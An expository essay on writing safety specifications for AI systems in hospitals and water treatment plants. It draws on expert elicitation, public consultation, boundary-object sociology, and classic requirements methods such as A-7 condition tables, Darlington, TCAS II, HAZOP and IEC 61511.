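Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in each of the four ranges, and pᵢ is the share that should have (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. An expert whose true values split 2, 8, 9 and 1 across the four ranges scores about 0.83. An expert whose values split 5, 5, 5 and 5, with half outside the stated range, scores about 0.0001. Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges were, because anyone can capture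 the true values by giving very wide ranges. Experts below a chosen calibration score get no weight.

Calibration works well for the water plant, where a process engineer can estimate how many microbes will survive a given dose and the laboratory can check. It is harder to use in the hospital, because deaths from a missing line in a letter are too rare to supply many test questions, and a clinician who is good at estimating admissions may be poor at estimating deaths. Calibration also can't be used to determine how bad an outcome is, because the records don't contain an answer to that question.

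The remaining option is to record the disagreement in the specification. The entry for the missing spleen could note that seven clinicians expect a minor effect and three think the patient could die, along with each side's reasons, the evidence that would change their minds, and the date when the hospital will review the question. It would also need an interim rule, such as treating the omission as potentially fatal. This makes the specification longer and leaves the developer without a single number to aim for. But a new clinical lead who reads it two years later will know that the question was open, which they could not have learned from an average of 2.9. Sometimes the parties can also act without resolving the disagreement. If the developer can easily add a check that every major operation on the chart appears in the draft, both groups of clinicians can support it.

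### Patients and the public

Whichever of these methods it uses, the hospital still has to decide whom to ask. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that advises MHRA, gathered views from beyond the professions in 2025 and 2026. About a third of the 761 responses to its call for evidence came from patients and the public, according to MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026). The commission asked, among other things, whether the current rules were too loose or too restrictive.

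| Respondents | Somewhat or too loose | Somewhat or too restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and the public | 77% | Not given |
| Health professionals | 52% | 37% |
| Health providers | 38% | 48% |
| Industry | Not given | 65% |

People chose whether to respond, so the figures don't measure opinion in Britain as a whole. They do show that a hospital and its own clinicians may tend toward different views, and that it isn't safe to assume either represents patients' views.

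One reason to include patients is that they bear the risk. Another is that clinicians have no special knowledge of how bad an outcome is to live with. A doctor can estimate the chance that a patient will misunderstand an automated letter, but the patient knows better how bad a week of worry would be. Patients and carers may also name losses that experts overlook. National Voices, a coalition of health charities, ran workshops for the Commission with 11 young people, 9 unpaid carers and 6 people with learning disabilities. The Commission reports that participants regarded exclusion as a risk to patient safety. For example, a booking system could sort every request correctly and still endanger someone who can't use it, and that harm wouldn't appear in a count of the system's errors.

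The people with learning disabilities also set "red lines" around high-stakes decisions and expected a stricter standard for acceptable error. If a hospital averages a red line with other scores, a large enough time saving can outweigh it, which defeats its purpose.

Some judgements need expertise. A vote can't settle whether a person without a spleen can die of an ordinary infection. Public expectations may also be impossible to meet. In a poll of 2,214 UK adults in December 2025, many said that AI must be at least as safe as the best health professionals, and a consistent minority thought it would never be safe enough. A hospital that followed either group could reject a system that makes fewer mistakes than its average doctor. Health professionals told the Commission that AI should support clinical judgement, not replace it. They expected to remain accountable for decisions, which gives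 them a fair claim to a say in those decisions.

Much of this conflict disappears if the hospital asks different people different questions. Clinicians can estimate how often a missing line leads to a death, and patients can say how long they would wait for a doctor to write the letter in order to avoid that risk. But someone must first decide which outcomes the clinicians should estimate, and if only clinicians decide, they may leave out exclusion. Patients should therefore help choose those outcomes.

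Patients and the public will also disagree among themselves. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports on three deliberative workshops where members of the public heard from experts before giving their views. Participants put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption. But Panakeia's account of its AI Airlock test stresses that faster results matter to patients. In another Airlock workshop, about a wellbeing assistant from the company Numan, the patient representative argued strongly for letting the assistant use people's clinical history, while the discussion also raised the danger that it would misread a blood test without the full medical background. Surveys for the Commission found that women, people aged 16 to 24 and people with lower or less secure incomes tend to be less supportive of AI in healthcare.

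A single patient on a committee therefore has the same limits as a single clinician. The Commission, which published its final report on 10 September 2026 (ai@cam, 2026), used small groups to hear concerns in depth and large polls to see how common they were. A hospital could do this on a smaller scale by asking a few people with learning disabilities to read real draft letters, then asking several hundred recent patients whether they share the problems the small group found.

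## Boundary objects and cooperation without full agreement on meaning

Some sociologists argue that people can work well together through boundary objects, such as the glucose error grid, without agreeing on everything. If they are right, a hospital can start using a discharge-summary model even though it can't first settle every disagreement among its clinicians, patients and developers.

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study of a museum, made the term "boundary object" widely known. It defines boundary objects as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". They are loosely structured when several groups use them together and tightly structured when a single group uses them for its own work. For example, a hospital and a developer can discuss "the discharge summary" in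 a meeting without defining it, while the developer's test program treats it as a file with eleven required fields.

### The museum in Berkeley

Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist with a sugar and shipping fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California in 1908. She wanted to record the state's wildlife before it disappeared. Joseph Grinnell, the first director, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors hoped to contribute to science and conservation, trappers mostly wanted money, and the university's administrators judged the museum by the funds and prestige it brought in.

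Star and Griesemer conclude from the history of Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". The scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and administrators involved never agreed on what the museum was for, but it became an important research collection. Its patron, Annie Alexander, contributed over 20,000 specimens.

Boundary objects are only half of their explanation for the museum's success, and the other half is Grinnell's strict rules for collecting, labelling and storing specimens. A trapper could know nothing about evolution as long as he delivered the skull intact. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, and two skulls in one batch arrived broken.

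Star and Griesemer admit that they tell the director's and the sponsor's stories much more fully than the collectors' or the trappers'. They also studied only one museum, which succeeded, so their case shows that people can cooperate without consensus but not how often such cooperation works.

They distinguish four types of boundary object. The examples from AI safety work in the table are illustrations, not theirs.

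| Type | What the groups share | At the museum | In AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | The stored specimens | A hazard log, where the safety officer looks for open risks and the developer looks for test cases |
| Ideal type | A simplified picture that fits no single case exactly | The idea of a species | A map of how a typical patient moves through the hospital |
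| Coincident boundary | The same outline with different contents | California, which collectors and biologists mapped differently | A water plant, where the developer maps sensors and the process engineer maps tanks |
| Standardised form | A fixed set of blanks that everyone fills in the same way | Forms for field notes | An incident report |

The idea of a boundary object became so popular that people applied it to almost anything open to more than one reading. Star objected to this in *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010). In her view, the groups sharing the object must also need it for work they do together, and must move back and forth between the loose shared version and their own more exact versions.

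The hospital's contract sentence about "unacceptable error" fails that test. It was merely ambiguous, because the engineer, the clinician and the safety officer each had an exact version in mind but none of them shared it with the others.

### Languages, people and drafts

Several related ideas explain cooperation through something other than a shared object. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison describes "trading zones" in physics, where theorists, experimenters and instrument builders worked together although they understood their subject differently. He compares them to peoples who trade using a simplified common language without sharing beliefs about the goods. In the hospital, pharmacists and engineers who meet every week might start to use a shared term that belongs fully to neither profession, such as "stop-miss" for a draft that leaves out a stopped medicine.

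Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that a person can be the link between fields. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to speak a specialism's language fluently without being able to practise it. An engineer who has spent a year on the wards may be able to discuss blood thinners with a doctor without being qualified to prescribe them. The drawback is that the hospital loses this knowledge when she leaves.

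Charlotte Lee studied a team designing a museum exhibition and noticed that many shared documents don't pass smoothly between groups. People use them to argue about who should do what. She called these documents boundary negotiating artefacts (2007). A first draft of a hazard log is often one. For example, the hospital lists the developer as responsible for a hazard, and the developer changes the entry to the hospital.

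### What a glossary can do

Paul Carlile, who studied product development in manufacturing, distinguished three boundaries between groups: different words, different meanings and conflicting interests. *Why Interdisciplinary Teams Fail* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2024) summarises the work needed to cross them as transferring, translating and transforming knowledge. The discharge-summary project has all three boundaries, and a glossary helps less with each successive one.

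When two groups use different words, the problem is easy to fix. British hospital staff write "TTO" for the medicines a patient takes home. An engineer may not know the abbreviation, but a one-line glossary entry explains it.

Words that the two groups use differently are harder to deal with. The developer uses "omission" to mean something in the chart that the draft leaves out, while the clinician uses it to mean anything the family doctor needs and doesn't get, whether or not it is in the chart. They can choose one meaning for the glossary, but a clear definition can still be wrong. The rule about medicines on the chart at discharge was clear but missed the blood thinner, and someone had to try the rule on a real case to find that out. A glossary therefore needs worked examples as well as definitions.

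Conflicting interests remain even when everyone means the same thing by the same words. Suppose both sides agree that leaving out a stopped blood thinner is a serious omission. The developer suggests that doctors confirm every stopped medicine on screen. At 40 seconds for each of 60 daily discharges, this would take doctors 40 minutes a day. The hospital would rather have an automatic check, which would cost the developer £30,000 to build. Their shared definition doesn't settle whether the hospital should give up the time or the developer should spend the money. They have to negotiate, and one side may have to change its product or its way of working.

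### Must both sides judge a case alike?

The argument for leaving some meanings open runs as follows:

1. People with different aims and understandings have cooperated successfully on shared objects.
2. Developers and hospital staff are in a similar position.
3. Settling every meaning would take a great deal of time and would often impose one profession's view on the others.

A safety specification can therefore leave some meanings open, as long as everyone can use it.

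The opposing argument starts from what a safety requirement is for:

1. A requirement protects a patient only if someone acts on it, for example by correcting a dangerous draft.
2. People act on their own reading of the requirement, the developer when testing the model and the doctor when signing a letter.
3. Where their readings differ, each may let a dangerous draft through because they assume that the other would have stopped it.

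A requirement therefore protects patients only if both sides would judge the same case alike.

The comparison with the museum is the weakest part of the case for leaving terms open. Grinnell could see that a trapper had sent a broken skull and ask for another, but a hospital may not learn that a developer understood "omission" differently until a patient bleeds. Grinnell also left much less open than the argument suggests, because his rules fixed how people collected and labeled specimens.

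Loose wording doesn't always prevent one profession from imposing its view. According to doc.surf's *boundary object*, the information scientist Isto Huvila used archaeological reports to argue that creating a boundary object always expresses some dominance of one group over others. If a contract leaves "serious" undefined, whoever runs the acceptance test, often the developer, will in practice decide what it means.

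But the opposing argument requires too much agreement. Two people can judge differently without putting patients at risk, provided the rule for disputed cases is cautious. The two clinicians each called 10 of the same 100 drafts unsafe but agreed on only 5. If one objection is enough to hold back a draft, the hospital stops 15, and the disagreement creates extra work but doesn't endanger anyone. If both have to object, the hospital stops only 5, and 10 drafts go out that one clinician considers unsafe.

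This works only when both people see every draft. A developer tests a sample before release and may never see the letters that doctors sign later. If the developer doesn't count a certain gap as an error, the model can pass the test with that gap, and the doctor may assume that the test checked for it. The developer and the doctor therefore need to agree on what counts as an error, or at least know that they disagree.

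### Evidence from AI projects

Researchers have observed or interviewed several teams in which people from different professions built medical AI together. None of the studies below measured harm to patients. Only one measured how accurately people made decisions, and the others give evidence about communication, trust and working routines.

*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Google wrote training materials for pathologists who would use an assistant it was building to find and grade cancer in images of prostate tissue. The pathologists asked questions that the engineers couldn't answer, such as how well the model handled crushed tissue. The engineers didn't know because the people who labelled the training data had recorded the cancer grade but not the condition of the tissue.

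The questions changed both the model and the training materials. Pathologists worried much more about missed tumours than false alarms, because they could catch a false alarm themselves but nothing would alert them to a missed tumour. The team then tuned the model to miss fewer tumours. It also added labels for difficult kinds of tissue, though only partly because of the training materials. The team had put off the expense until the model stopped improving and the engineers needed the labels for their own work.

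Some of the progress came from asking better questions. When the team asked engineers on another project what a model took as input, one answered "images and metadata". The same engineer, asked what information a doctor would normally use that the model lacked, explained that it had not been trained on how the disease progressed over time.

Cai and colleagues call the materials both a boundary object and a boundary negotiating artefact. The second term, which is Lee's, fits better because the engineers changed what they were trying to build rather than simply keeping their own understanding of the model.

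Twenty pathologists then read the materials and graded biopsies with and without the assistant. Many of the 17 who gave feedback afterwards particularly valued the advice to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if they were unsure between the two lowest grades and the assistant gave the lower one. Nine of the 17 mentioned this advice when asked what they remembered. With the assistant, those nine graded 78 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 72 per cent for the other eight. Without the assistant, the nine scored 71 per cent and the eight scored 69 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

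The similar scores without the assistant suggest that the nine were not simply better pathologists, though they may have been more attentive to new tools. Cai and colleagues draw no conclusion about cause, because they gave the materials to every participant and thought of the comparison only afterwards. To find out whether the advice improves grading, a trial would have to give it to only some pathologists, chosen at random.

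Yao and colleagues studied only communication. They interviewed six clinical and seven technical experts from two American university projects that applied language technology to speech therapy. The two groups sorted the same data into different categories and used specialised terms the other didn't share. Even "model" can mean different things to a clinician and an AI researcher. Discussion went better when it centred on concrete clinical data, which served as a boundary object, and when someone who knew both fields could translate. These translators are close to what Collins and Evans described. The interviews can't show whether teams with a translator fail less often or build safer systems, although the paper's title suggests an explanation of why teams fail.

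The longest of these studies, *Before Deployment* (Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen, 2026), followed Apollo, a commercial system that flags urgent findings on brain scans, at a Danish hospital from 2019 to 2024. It draws on about 60 hours of observation, six interviews, three workshops and more than 30 documents. Hospital staff and developers used workflow maps, pilot plans and slides to connect clinicians' idea of "workflow" with developers' idea of "integration" and administrators' idea of "responsibility". The participants never settled on a single definition of Apollo. Some saw it as a way to save time, while others saw a legal risk or more paperwork. The project continued anyway, which supports Star and Griesemer's main claim that groups can cooperate without agreeing on what a shared object means.

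It was harder to leave the meaning of "urgent" open. Radiographers said that everyone called their own patient urgent, so they had to decide each patient's actual place in the queue, depending on the scanner, the staff and who could move the patient. They would have to weigh an urgent flag from Apollo alongside everyone else's claims.

In January 2022, the hospital ran a two-day pilot to test whether Apollo could work under clinical conditions. The team sent it 11 cases, and after an hour it had completed none. One type of image, critical for detecting strokes, did not transfer properly when staff uploaded scans by hand. Automatic transfer solved the problem. A radiologist also found the red highlighting stressful, especially when it marked scans that staff had already reviewed.

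These are useful discoveries, but the pilot did not test whether Apollo's findings were correct. For part of the study, the first author also managed the project at the company that makes Apollo. That gave her unusual access and a reason to see the collaboration favourably, though she reports its failures in detail.

At a planning workshop in 2023, a radiographer asked who would be responsible if a neurologist acted on a wrong flag. A senior neurologist replied that the decision stayed with the doctor. Everyone could accept this answer, but it doesn't cover the case where Apollo flags a scan correctly and nobody looks at the flag in time. There may then be no decision for a doctor to own. Staff had already worried that someone might use the system's output to blame them later. More precise language would expose this conflict of interests, but the hospital would still have to decide who is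 responsible for checking the flags.

People who weren't there for these discussions may misunderstand what their colleagues agreed. In *If You're Going to Trust the Machine*, Winter and Carusi studied three algorithms for the early diagnosis of pulmonary hypertension, a rare disease that causes high blood pressure in the lungs. They argue that clinicians who helped to choose and refine the criteria for comparison can question the results, while those who weren't involved may trust the algorithm blindly. *(De)troubling transparency* (2022) adds that clinicians find an algorithm less alien when they can recognise their own ways of working in it. This companion paper is based on three interviews about one algorithm in early development. Both papers concern trust, which makes patients safer only if the algorithm is trustworthy.

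A hospital that adopts a discharge-summary model developed with another hospital's doctors gets the finished specification but not the conversations behind it. Recording the disputed cases in the specification would help the adopting hospital.

### Labels and concrete scenarios

An MHRA workshop in February 2026 suggests why cases are useful. Clinicians, regulators, AI specialists, patient representatives and other participants discussed when a product based on a language model becomes a medical device under the law. They found terms such as "wellness" and "lifestyle" confusing. For example, advice to walk 10,000 steps a day usually sounds like lifestyle advice, but participants thought it could be medical advice for someone taking medication for obesity. They were also unsure whether a system that tells a user she is anaemic, rather than low in iron, has made a diagnosis.

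The MHRA reports that when participants discussed a product's purpose in the abstract, they treated labels and disclaimers as meaningful signs of what it was. When they considered concrete scenarios, their judgements depended far more on what the product did. In one scenario, participants came to see Numan's wellness assistant more as a medical device once it combined clinician-reviewed blood results, memory of earlier conversations and condition-specific advice, although each feature might have seemed low-risk on its own.

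MHRA doesn't say how many participants changed their minds, and judging by function doesn't guarantee agreement. The question was also whether the law should cover a product, not whether the product was safe. Wording still influenced participants, who regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice but not "You may have this disease." A frightened patient might react to both in the same way.

A clinician and an engineer could easily test a specification before the hospital and the developer sign it. Each would judge the same 20 drafts without seeing the other's answers. If they disagree about a draft, they can look for the word in the specification that they read differently.

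### Fixing some words and leaving others open

One compromise is to fix the wording wherever two people checking the same record would get the same answer, and leave the rest to local interpretation. This works well for the blood thinner, where the specification could say, "For every medicine that the chart records as stopped during the stay, the summary names the medicine and states that doctors stopped it." A clinician and a test program would both reject the draft that left this out. For more complicated rules, the parties could use a table of conditions and required outputs.

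The compromise also works for a rule that letters should have a suitable tone. A maternity ward and a stroke ward will write differently, and neither needs the developer's permission. If a ward chooses the wrong tone, the usual result is a phone call from a confused reader.

A rule that the summary must list every "major operation" is more difficult, because it seems checkable but isn't. Suppose the developer counts operations under general anaesthetic. This includes removing wisdom teeth but can exclude fitting a pacemaker, which surgeons often do under local anaesthetic. The family doctor needs to know about the pacemaker because it affects whether the patient can safely have some scans. Both sides might sign this rule without discussion because it looks settled. To make it checkable, they would need to agree on a list of operations.

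The compromise fails when a case is dangerous and no wording in the specification can settle it. Suppose a doctor suspects that a patient's partner caused her injuries. If the letter mentions this, the partner may read it at home, but if it doesn't, the family doctor may not realise she is in danger. The right choice depends on the patient's situation and wishes, so nobody can check it against the chart. If the specification leaves the matter to local interpretation and a busy doctor signs the draft unchanged, the model's draft determines whether the letter mentions the suspicion.

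For such cases, the parties can specify who decides what the letter says instead of specifying its content. The specification could require that, whenever the record mentions suspected abuse, the system hold the draft until a named senior doctor has spoken to the patient and written that part of the letter. The developer can test whether the system holds the draft, and the hospital can check who wrote the passage, even if two good doctors would have written it differently.

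## Requirements documents that experts and programmers could both read

Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, engineers made three of the best-known attempts to write requirements that specialists and programmers could both check. The requirements were for a Navy attack aircraft, the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant and a device that helps airliners avoid collisions. In each case, the engineers replaced much of the usual prose with tables.

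### Pilots, programmers and the A-7

In the late 1970s, the US Naval Research Laboratory and the Naval Weapons Center set out to rewrite the flight program of the A-7 aircraft, which calculated the aircraft's position and the moment to release a weapon. The new program had to meet the same requirements as the old one, but nobody had written those requirements down. Heninger (1980), in *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems*, recalls that no available document was entirely accurate and no single person knew all the answers. People sometimes answered the same question differently, and the team could settle some points only by experimenting with the old program.

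Kathryn Heninger, David Parnas and two colleagues developed a method for writing the requirements. Developing and applying it took about 17 person-months and produced a 500-page document that replaced several shelves of paper.

The team drew up the table of contents before they looked at the aircraft, because people who start from the available material tend to ask only the questions they can answer from it. One chapter covered how close each output had to be to its ideal value. Another covered what the program should do if a sensor failed or the pilot keyed in invalid data. For that chapter, the team took a list of possible failures to pilots and maintenance programmers and asked what they would like to happen and what was feasible. Heninger reasoned that a pilot knows better than a programmer whether a response would make his job harder.

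The team also filled in a standard form for each of the program's 70 inputs and 95 outputs. While describing one switch, they realised they had to define what value it would have while the pilot was turning it between positions, so they asked the same question about every other switch. Similarly, once a clinician notices that a draft leaves out a stopped medicine, a hospital could use the form for every other item on the chart to specify what the draft should contain if doctors cancel that item.

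The most transferable idea may be a list of "fundamental assumptions" that the team expected to always hold. At a meeting, the engineers and programmers who maintained the software rejected all but four. One rejected assumption was that the computer would never calculate weapon release for more than one target at a time. Heninger explains that reviewers recognise an error much more easily than an omission. The process engineer at the water plant might never think to mention that the utility sometimes drains half the contact tank, but if the developer wrote "the contact tank is always full", she would correct it at once.

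### A missing case in the chlorine rules

The first version of the A-7 document described the program's behaviour in prose. Readers struggled to find answers in it and missed its gaps and contradictions. Heninger and her colleagues therefore invented condition tables, which list the circumstances that lead to each output.

Suppose the requirements for the chlorine model include this passage:

"The model recommends the standard dose in clear water and the high dose in cloudy water. When the contact tank is half empty for cleaning, the model recommends the high dose even in clear water. If the cloudiness sensor fails, the operator chooses the dose."

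It sounds complete. As a condition table, with "clear" and "cloudy" defined as below 1 unit of turbidity and 1 unit or above, it looks like this:

| Contact tank | Standard dose if | High dose if | Operator chooses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Sensor works and water is clear | Sensor works and water is cloudy | Sensor has failed |
| Half empty | Never | Sensor works and water is clear | Sensor has failed |

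Heitmeyer, in *Software Cost Reduction*, gives two tests that each row of such a table must pass. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the conditions in a row, then

Coverage: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ c₃ is always true

Disjointness: c₁ ∧ c₂, c₁ ∧ c₃ and c₂ ∧ c₃ are always false

In words, at least one condition must hold in every situation, and no two may hold at once.

The row for a full tank passes both tests, but the row for a half-empty tank fails the coverage test. If the sensor works and the water is cloudy, none of its conditions holds. That could happen if a storm arrives during cleaning, when the water carries more microbes and spends only 15 minutes in the tank. Most readers of the prose would assume the high dose applies, because of the word "even". The process engineer may know that the high dose isn't enough in 15 minutes and that the plant should stop supplying water. The developer can see from the table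 that this case is missing and ask her what should happen.

The disjointness test detects a different mistake. Suppose someone shortens "sensor works and water is clear" to "reading below 1". A broken sensor may read zero, so with a full tank the table would require both the standard dose and the operator's choice.

Even careful reviewers overlook such mistakes. Two independent teams had inspected the A-7 document, but in 1996 the Naval Research Laboratory checked its tables with a program and found 17 missing cases and 57 ambiguities. Heitmeyer also describes a 1998 study at Rockwell in which software found 28 errors, many of them serious, in the specification of a flight guidance system. The project leader had called the specification "our best effort at producing a correct specification manually".

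These results suggest that programs should check coverage and disjointness, which would leave experts more time to consider whether each entry is right. But a program can't detect a missing row. If nobody had told the developer about the cleaning, the table would contain only the row for a full tank and pass both checks.

### Darlington and the cost of writing tables late

At Darlington, a four-reactor nuclear plant east of Toronto, engineers wrote the tables only after they had finished the software. Each reactor has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid poison that also stops the reaction. According to *Case study* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1994), the plant's owner, Ontario Hydro, decided in 1982 to let computers make all of the shutdown decisions, which was new in Canada and raised questions about how to develop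 and license such a system.

The software came to about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal, as Kelly, in *Parnas Tables*, recounts. The nuclear regulator raised concerns about it in 1987 and brought in Parnas as a consultant. He found the testing surprisingly rigorous but the requirements documents not detailed enough, according to Lawford (2015), in *qualification of pvs for systematic design verification*. Parnas recommended a comparison in three steps:

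1. Write tables of what each part of the program should do, based on the requirements documents and the knowledge of domain experts.
2. Write tables of what each part of the program actually does, based on the code.
3. Have an independent team try to prove by hand that the two sets of tables are equivalent.

The plant came online in 1990. Heitmeyer reports that inspecting the tables cost millions of dollars, and critics of the method often cite the difficulty and expense of that review. Some of the cost probably arose because analysts had to reconstruct requirements for code that already existed.

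Rigorous testing could not make up for vague requirements, because a tester needs to know the right answer. Before the A-7 document existed, testers had to infer from the code what the program was supposed to do. A test based on the code alone can confirm only that the program does what its programmers wrote. A hospital risks a similar mistake if it buys a finished drafting model and then bases the specification on what the model already does well.

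### A notation for people who fly aircraft

TCAS II is an airliner system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. In *Requirements specification for process-control systems*, Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1994) wrote its requirements in a formal language, which a computer can analyse because each symbol has one exact meaning. Formal languages usually rely on logical symbols that few pilots or aviation engineers can read, so the researchers wanted a language that would let experts in the field review the requirements without being computer scientists or mathematicians.

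Much of the logic appears in what the researchers call AND/OR tables. Each row is a simple statement, and each column is a combination of answers. The result follows if every answer in at least one column is correct. A hospital could use the same layout for a rule about when the system must hold back a draft discharge summary:

| Hold the draft if | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| The system can read the patient's chart | True | False |
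| The chart records a stopped medicine | True | Either |
| The draft states that doctors stopped it | False | Either |

A clinician can read down the Case A column and recognise the missing blood thinner, and a programmer can turn the same column into code. The table is therefore a boundary object, but it leaves less room for interpretation than most because both readers would hold the same drafts.

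*Requirements specification for process-control systems* presents TCAS II as a demonstration that such a specification is practical for a complex system and that application experts can read and review it. A demonstration can't show that experts find more errors in this notation than in good prose. To measure that, researchers would have to put the same deliberate mistakes into both versions and give each to a different group of pilots.

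### "No", "more" and "late"

Tables are most useful once people know which situations to include. Engineers in the chemical industry use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to look for them. The British company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. A team of designers, operators and safety specialists takes one part of a process at a time and states what it should do. The team applies a fixed list of guide words to that intention to identify possible deviations. For each deviation that makes sense, they ask what could cause it, what would follow, what protection already exists and what else they need.

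For the chlorine model, the intention might be "every hour, the model recommends a dose that suits the incoming water".

**No.** The operator receives no recommendation, perhaps because the network has failed. If the pump stays at its last setting, the dose may be too low after a storm. The team could require an alarm within five minutes and a return to the plant's dosing table.

**More.** The model recommends far more chlorine than the water needs, perhaps because a dirty sensor makes the existing level look low. Most customers would notice only the taste, but a dialysis clinic with a worn filter could injure its patients. The team could require a second person's approval for any dose above a set maximum, and a telephone call to the clinic if the level in the mains rises.

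A **late** recommendation suits the water that entered the plant 40 minutes ago, perhaps because a laboratory result waited in a queue. The team could require a timestamp on each recommendation and tell the operator to ignore any more than ten minutes old.

"Late" is probably the deviation a developer is least likely to find alone. If the developer tests the model by matching each recommended dose to the water data it received, every late recommendation will count as correct. The operator, however, knows how long a sample can sit in the laboratory.

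A HAZOP can't guarantee that the list is complete, because the result depends on who attends. A team without an operator might apply the guide word "late" and find nothing wrong.

### What IEC 61511 asks for

The international standard IEC 61511 applies to safety instrumented systems in process plants such as oil refineries and chemical works. These systems use sensors, logic and devices such as valves to bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. Each protective action is called a safety function. HSE's *Control systems* describes a safety function as preventing a hazard from starting, or detecting one and then ending it or reducing its consequences. HSE counts everything the function needs as part of the safety system, including utilities such as the power supply.

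Suppose the water plant adds a function that closes the outlet valve if chlorine at the end of the contact tank stays below 0.3 milligrams per litre for two minutes. IEC 61511 requires a safety requirements specification before engineers design the system. Its main contents are:

- what the function measures, the value at which it acts, what it does and the logic that connects them
- the safe state, and any states that are safe separately but dangerous together
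- the likely causes of a demand on the function, and how often they will occur
- how quickly the function must act
- how reliable it must be, stated as a safety integrity level that limits failures on demand
- how often staff must test it
- the highest acceptable rate of unnecessary shutdowns
- what happens during start-up, maintenance, manual shutdown and restart, and when staff bypass the function or the system detects a fault

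Most of these entries need knowledge from more than one profession. A closed outlet valve may be safe by itself, but if a neighbouring plant is also closed, the town has no water to fight fires. The process engineer knows about the neighbouring plant, and the developer knows how often the model might recommend a dose low enough to trigger the function. If this happened in 1 of every 10,000 hourly recommendations and the operator accepted them all, the function would have to act about 0.9 times a year. An update that raised the rate to 1 in 1,000 would increase that to about 9 times a year.

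This matters because HSE distinguishes functions that act no more than once a year from those that act more often. The update would move the valve function from one group to the other without any change to the valve itself. The list also requires the parties to set separate limits for failing to act and for acting unnecessarily.

Measurement accuracy needs similar care. In a simplified nuclear example, Heitmeyer uses three sensors that measure water pressure in pounds per square inch. "The sensors shall be accurate to within 1" could mean that each sensor must be accurate to within 1, or only that their average must be. The first requirement is much stricter. If one sensor reads 10 too high, another reads 10 too low and the third is exact, the average is correct even though two sensors are badly wrong.

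### How often the specification is at fault

The figure most often used to justify this work comes from HSE's review of 34 incidents in which control systems failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of incidents:

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
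| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification was the most common primary cause, but the review can't show what share of all control-system failures specification accounts for. The incidents are not a random sample, because HSE used them to raise awareness of obvious, preventable defects. Even in a random sample, 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent. The cases are also old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the incident analysis from the 1995 edition unchanged, although HSE maintained that the lessons still applied.

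Choosing a primary cause also involves judgement. If a valve sticks because nobody tested it, one investigator may blame maintenance and another may blame the specification for not requiring tests. With hindsight, people can describe almost any accident as something the specification should have covered.

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines software errors on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These errors most often came from problems with requirements, including mismatches between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system.

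Engineers found all 209 of these errors during integration and system testing, when they ran the parts together. Lutz's sample therefore leaves out errors that appeared only in flight and mistakes that programmers had already caught while testing individual parts, which would tend to be ordinary coding errors. This selection probably overstates the share of errors that came from requirements over the whole project. But every earlier check had missed the requirements errors in the sample, which is a good reason to look for them sooner.

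The two studies have different biases but support the same conclusion. They are reasonable grounds for spending time on the specification, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how many of a language model's failures a better specification would prevent, because all of the software studied followed rules that people had written.

### When nobody can list the behaviour in advance

The main objection to using these methods for AI is that they assume people can list a system's behaviour in advance. Heninger's team could describe the A-7 program's behaviour exactly because, unusually, the program already existed. She expected requirements for a new program to describe a range of acceptable behaviours instead. Lutz and Mikulski argue in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that even with conventional software, engineers continue to discover requirements during deployment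 and afterwards, especially in complicated or highly interactive systems.

A language model makes the problem much worse, because nobody can write a row for every possible chart and letter. The comparison that Parnas recommended at Darlington also fails at its middle step, because analysts can't read the billions of numbers inside a language model and write a table of what they do, as they could with FORTRAN.

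Part of the A-7 method still works if the hospital divides the letter into smaller outputs. Heninger concedes that her approach "breaks down somewhat" for a general-purpose device such as a terminal, which can display many kinds of information. The A-7 had one such device, a panel that could show the aircraft's position, the wind speed or the state of a sensor. The team wrote the requirements as if each kind of information had its own panel, which produced 48 functions, and added rules for which function controlled the real panel.

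A hospital could treat the medicines, allergies and follow-up appointments in a discharge summary as separate outputs, each with its own table, even if the model writes them all at once. This would be a partial specification of the model's behaviour, because the paragraph describing the patient's stay would still have no table.

A table can also cover unforeseen cases with a final column for "anything else", in which a doctor writes that part of the letter. Adding this column always makes the table pass the coverage test, but the system may still fail to recognise that a case belongs there. Similarly, if a chlorine sensor fails but continues to report a plausible number, the system treats it as a working sensor.

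HAZOP depends less on knowing how the system works, since the team starts from what could go wrong with the output. The guide word "no" could mean that the draft has no medicines section, and "late" could mean that the letter arrives after the family doctor has renewed the prescription. But "other than", which refers to something completely different from the intention, covers an open-ended range of deviations when the output is text. The team can work through the deviations they think of and add new ones from incident reports, as long as nobody treats the list as finished.

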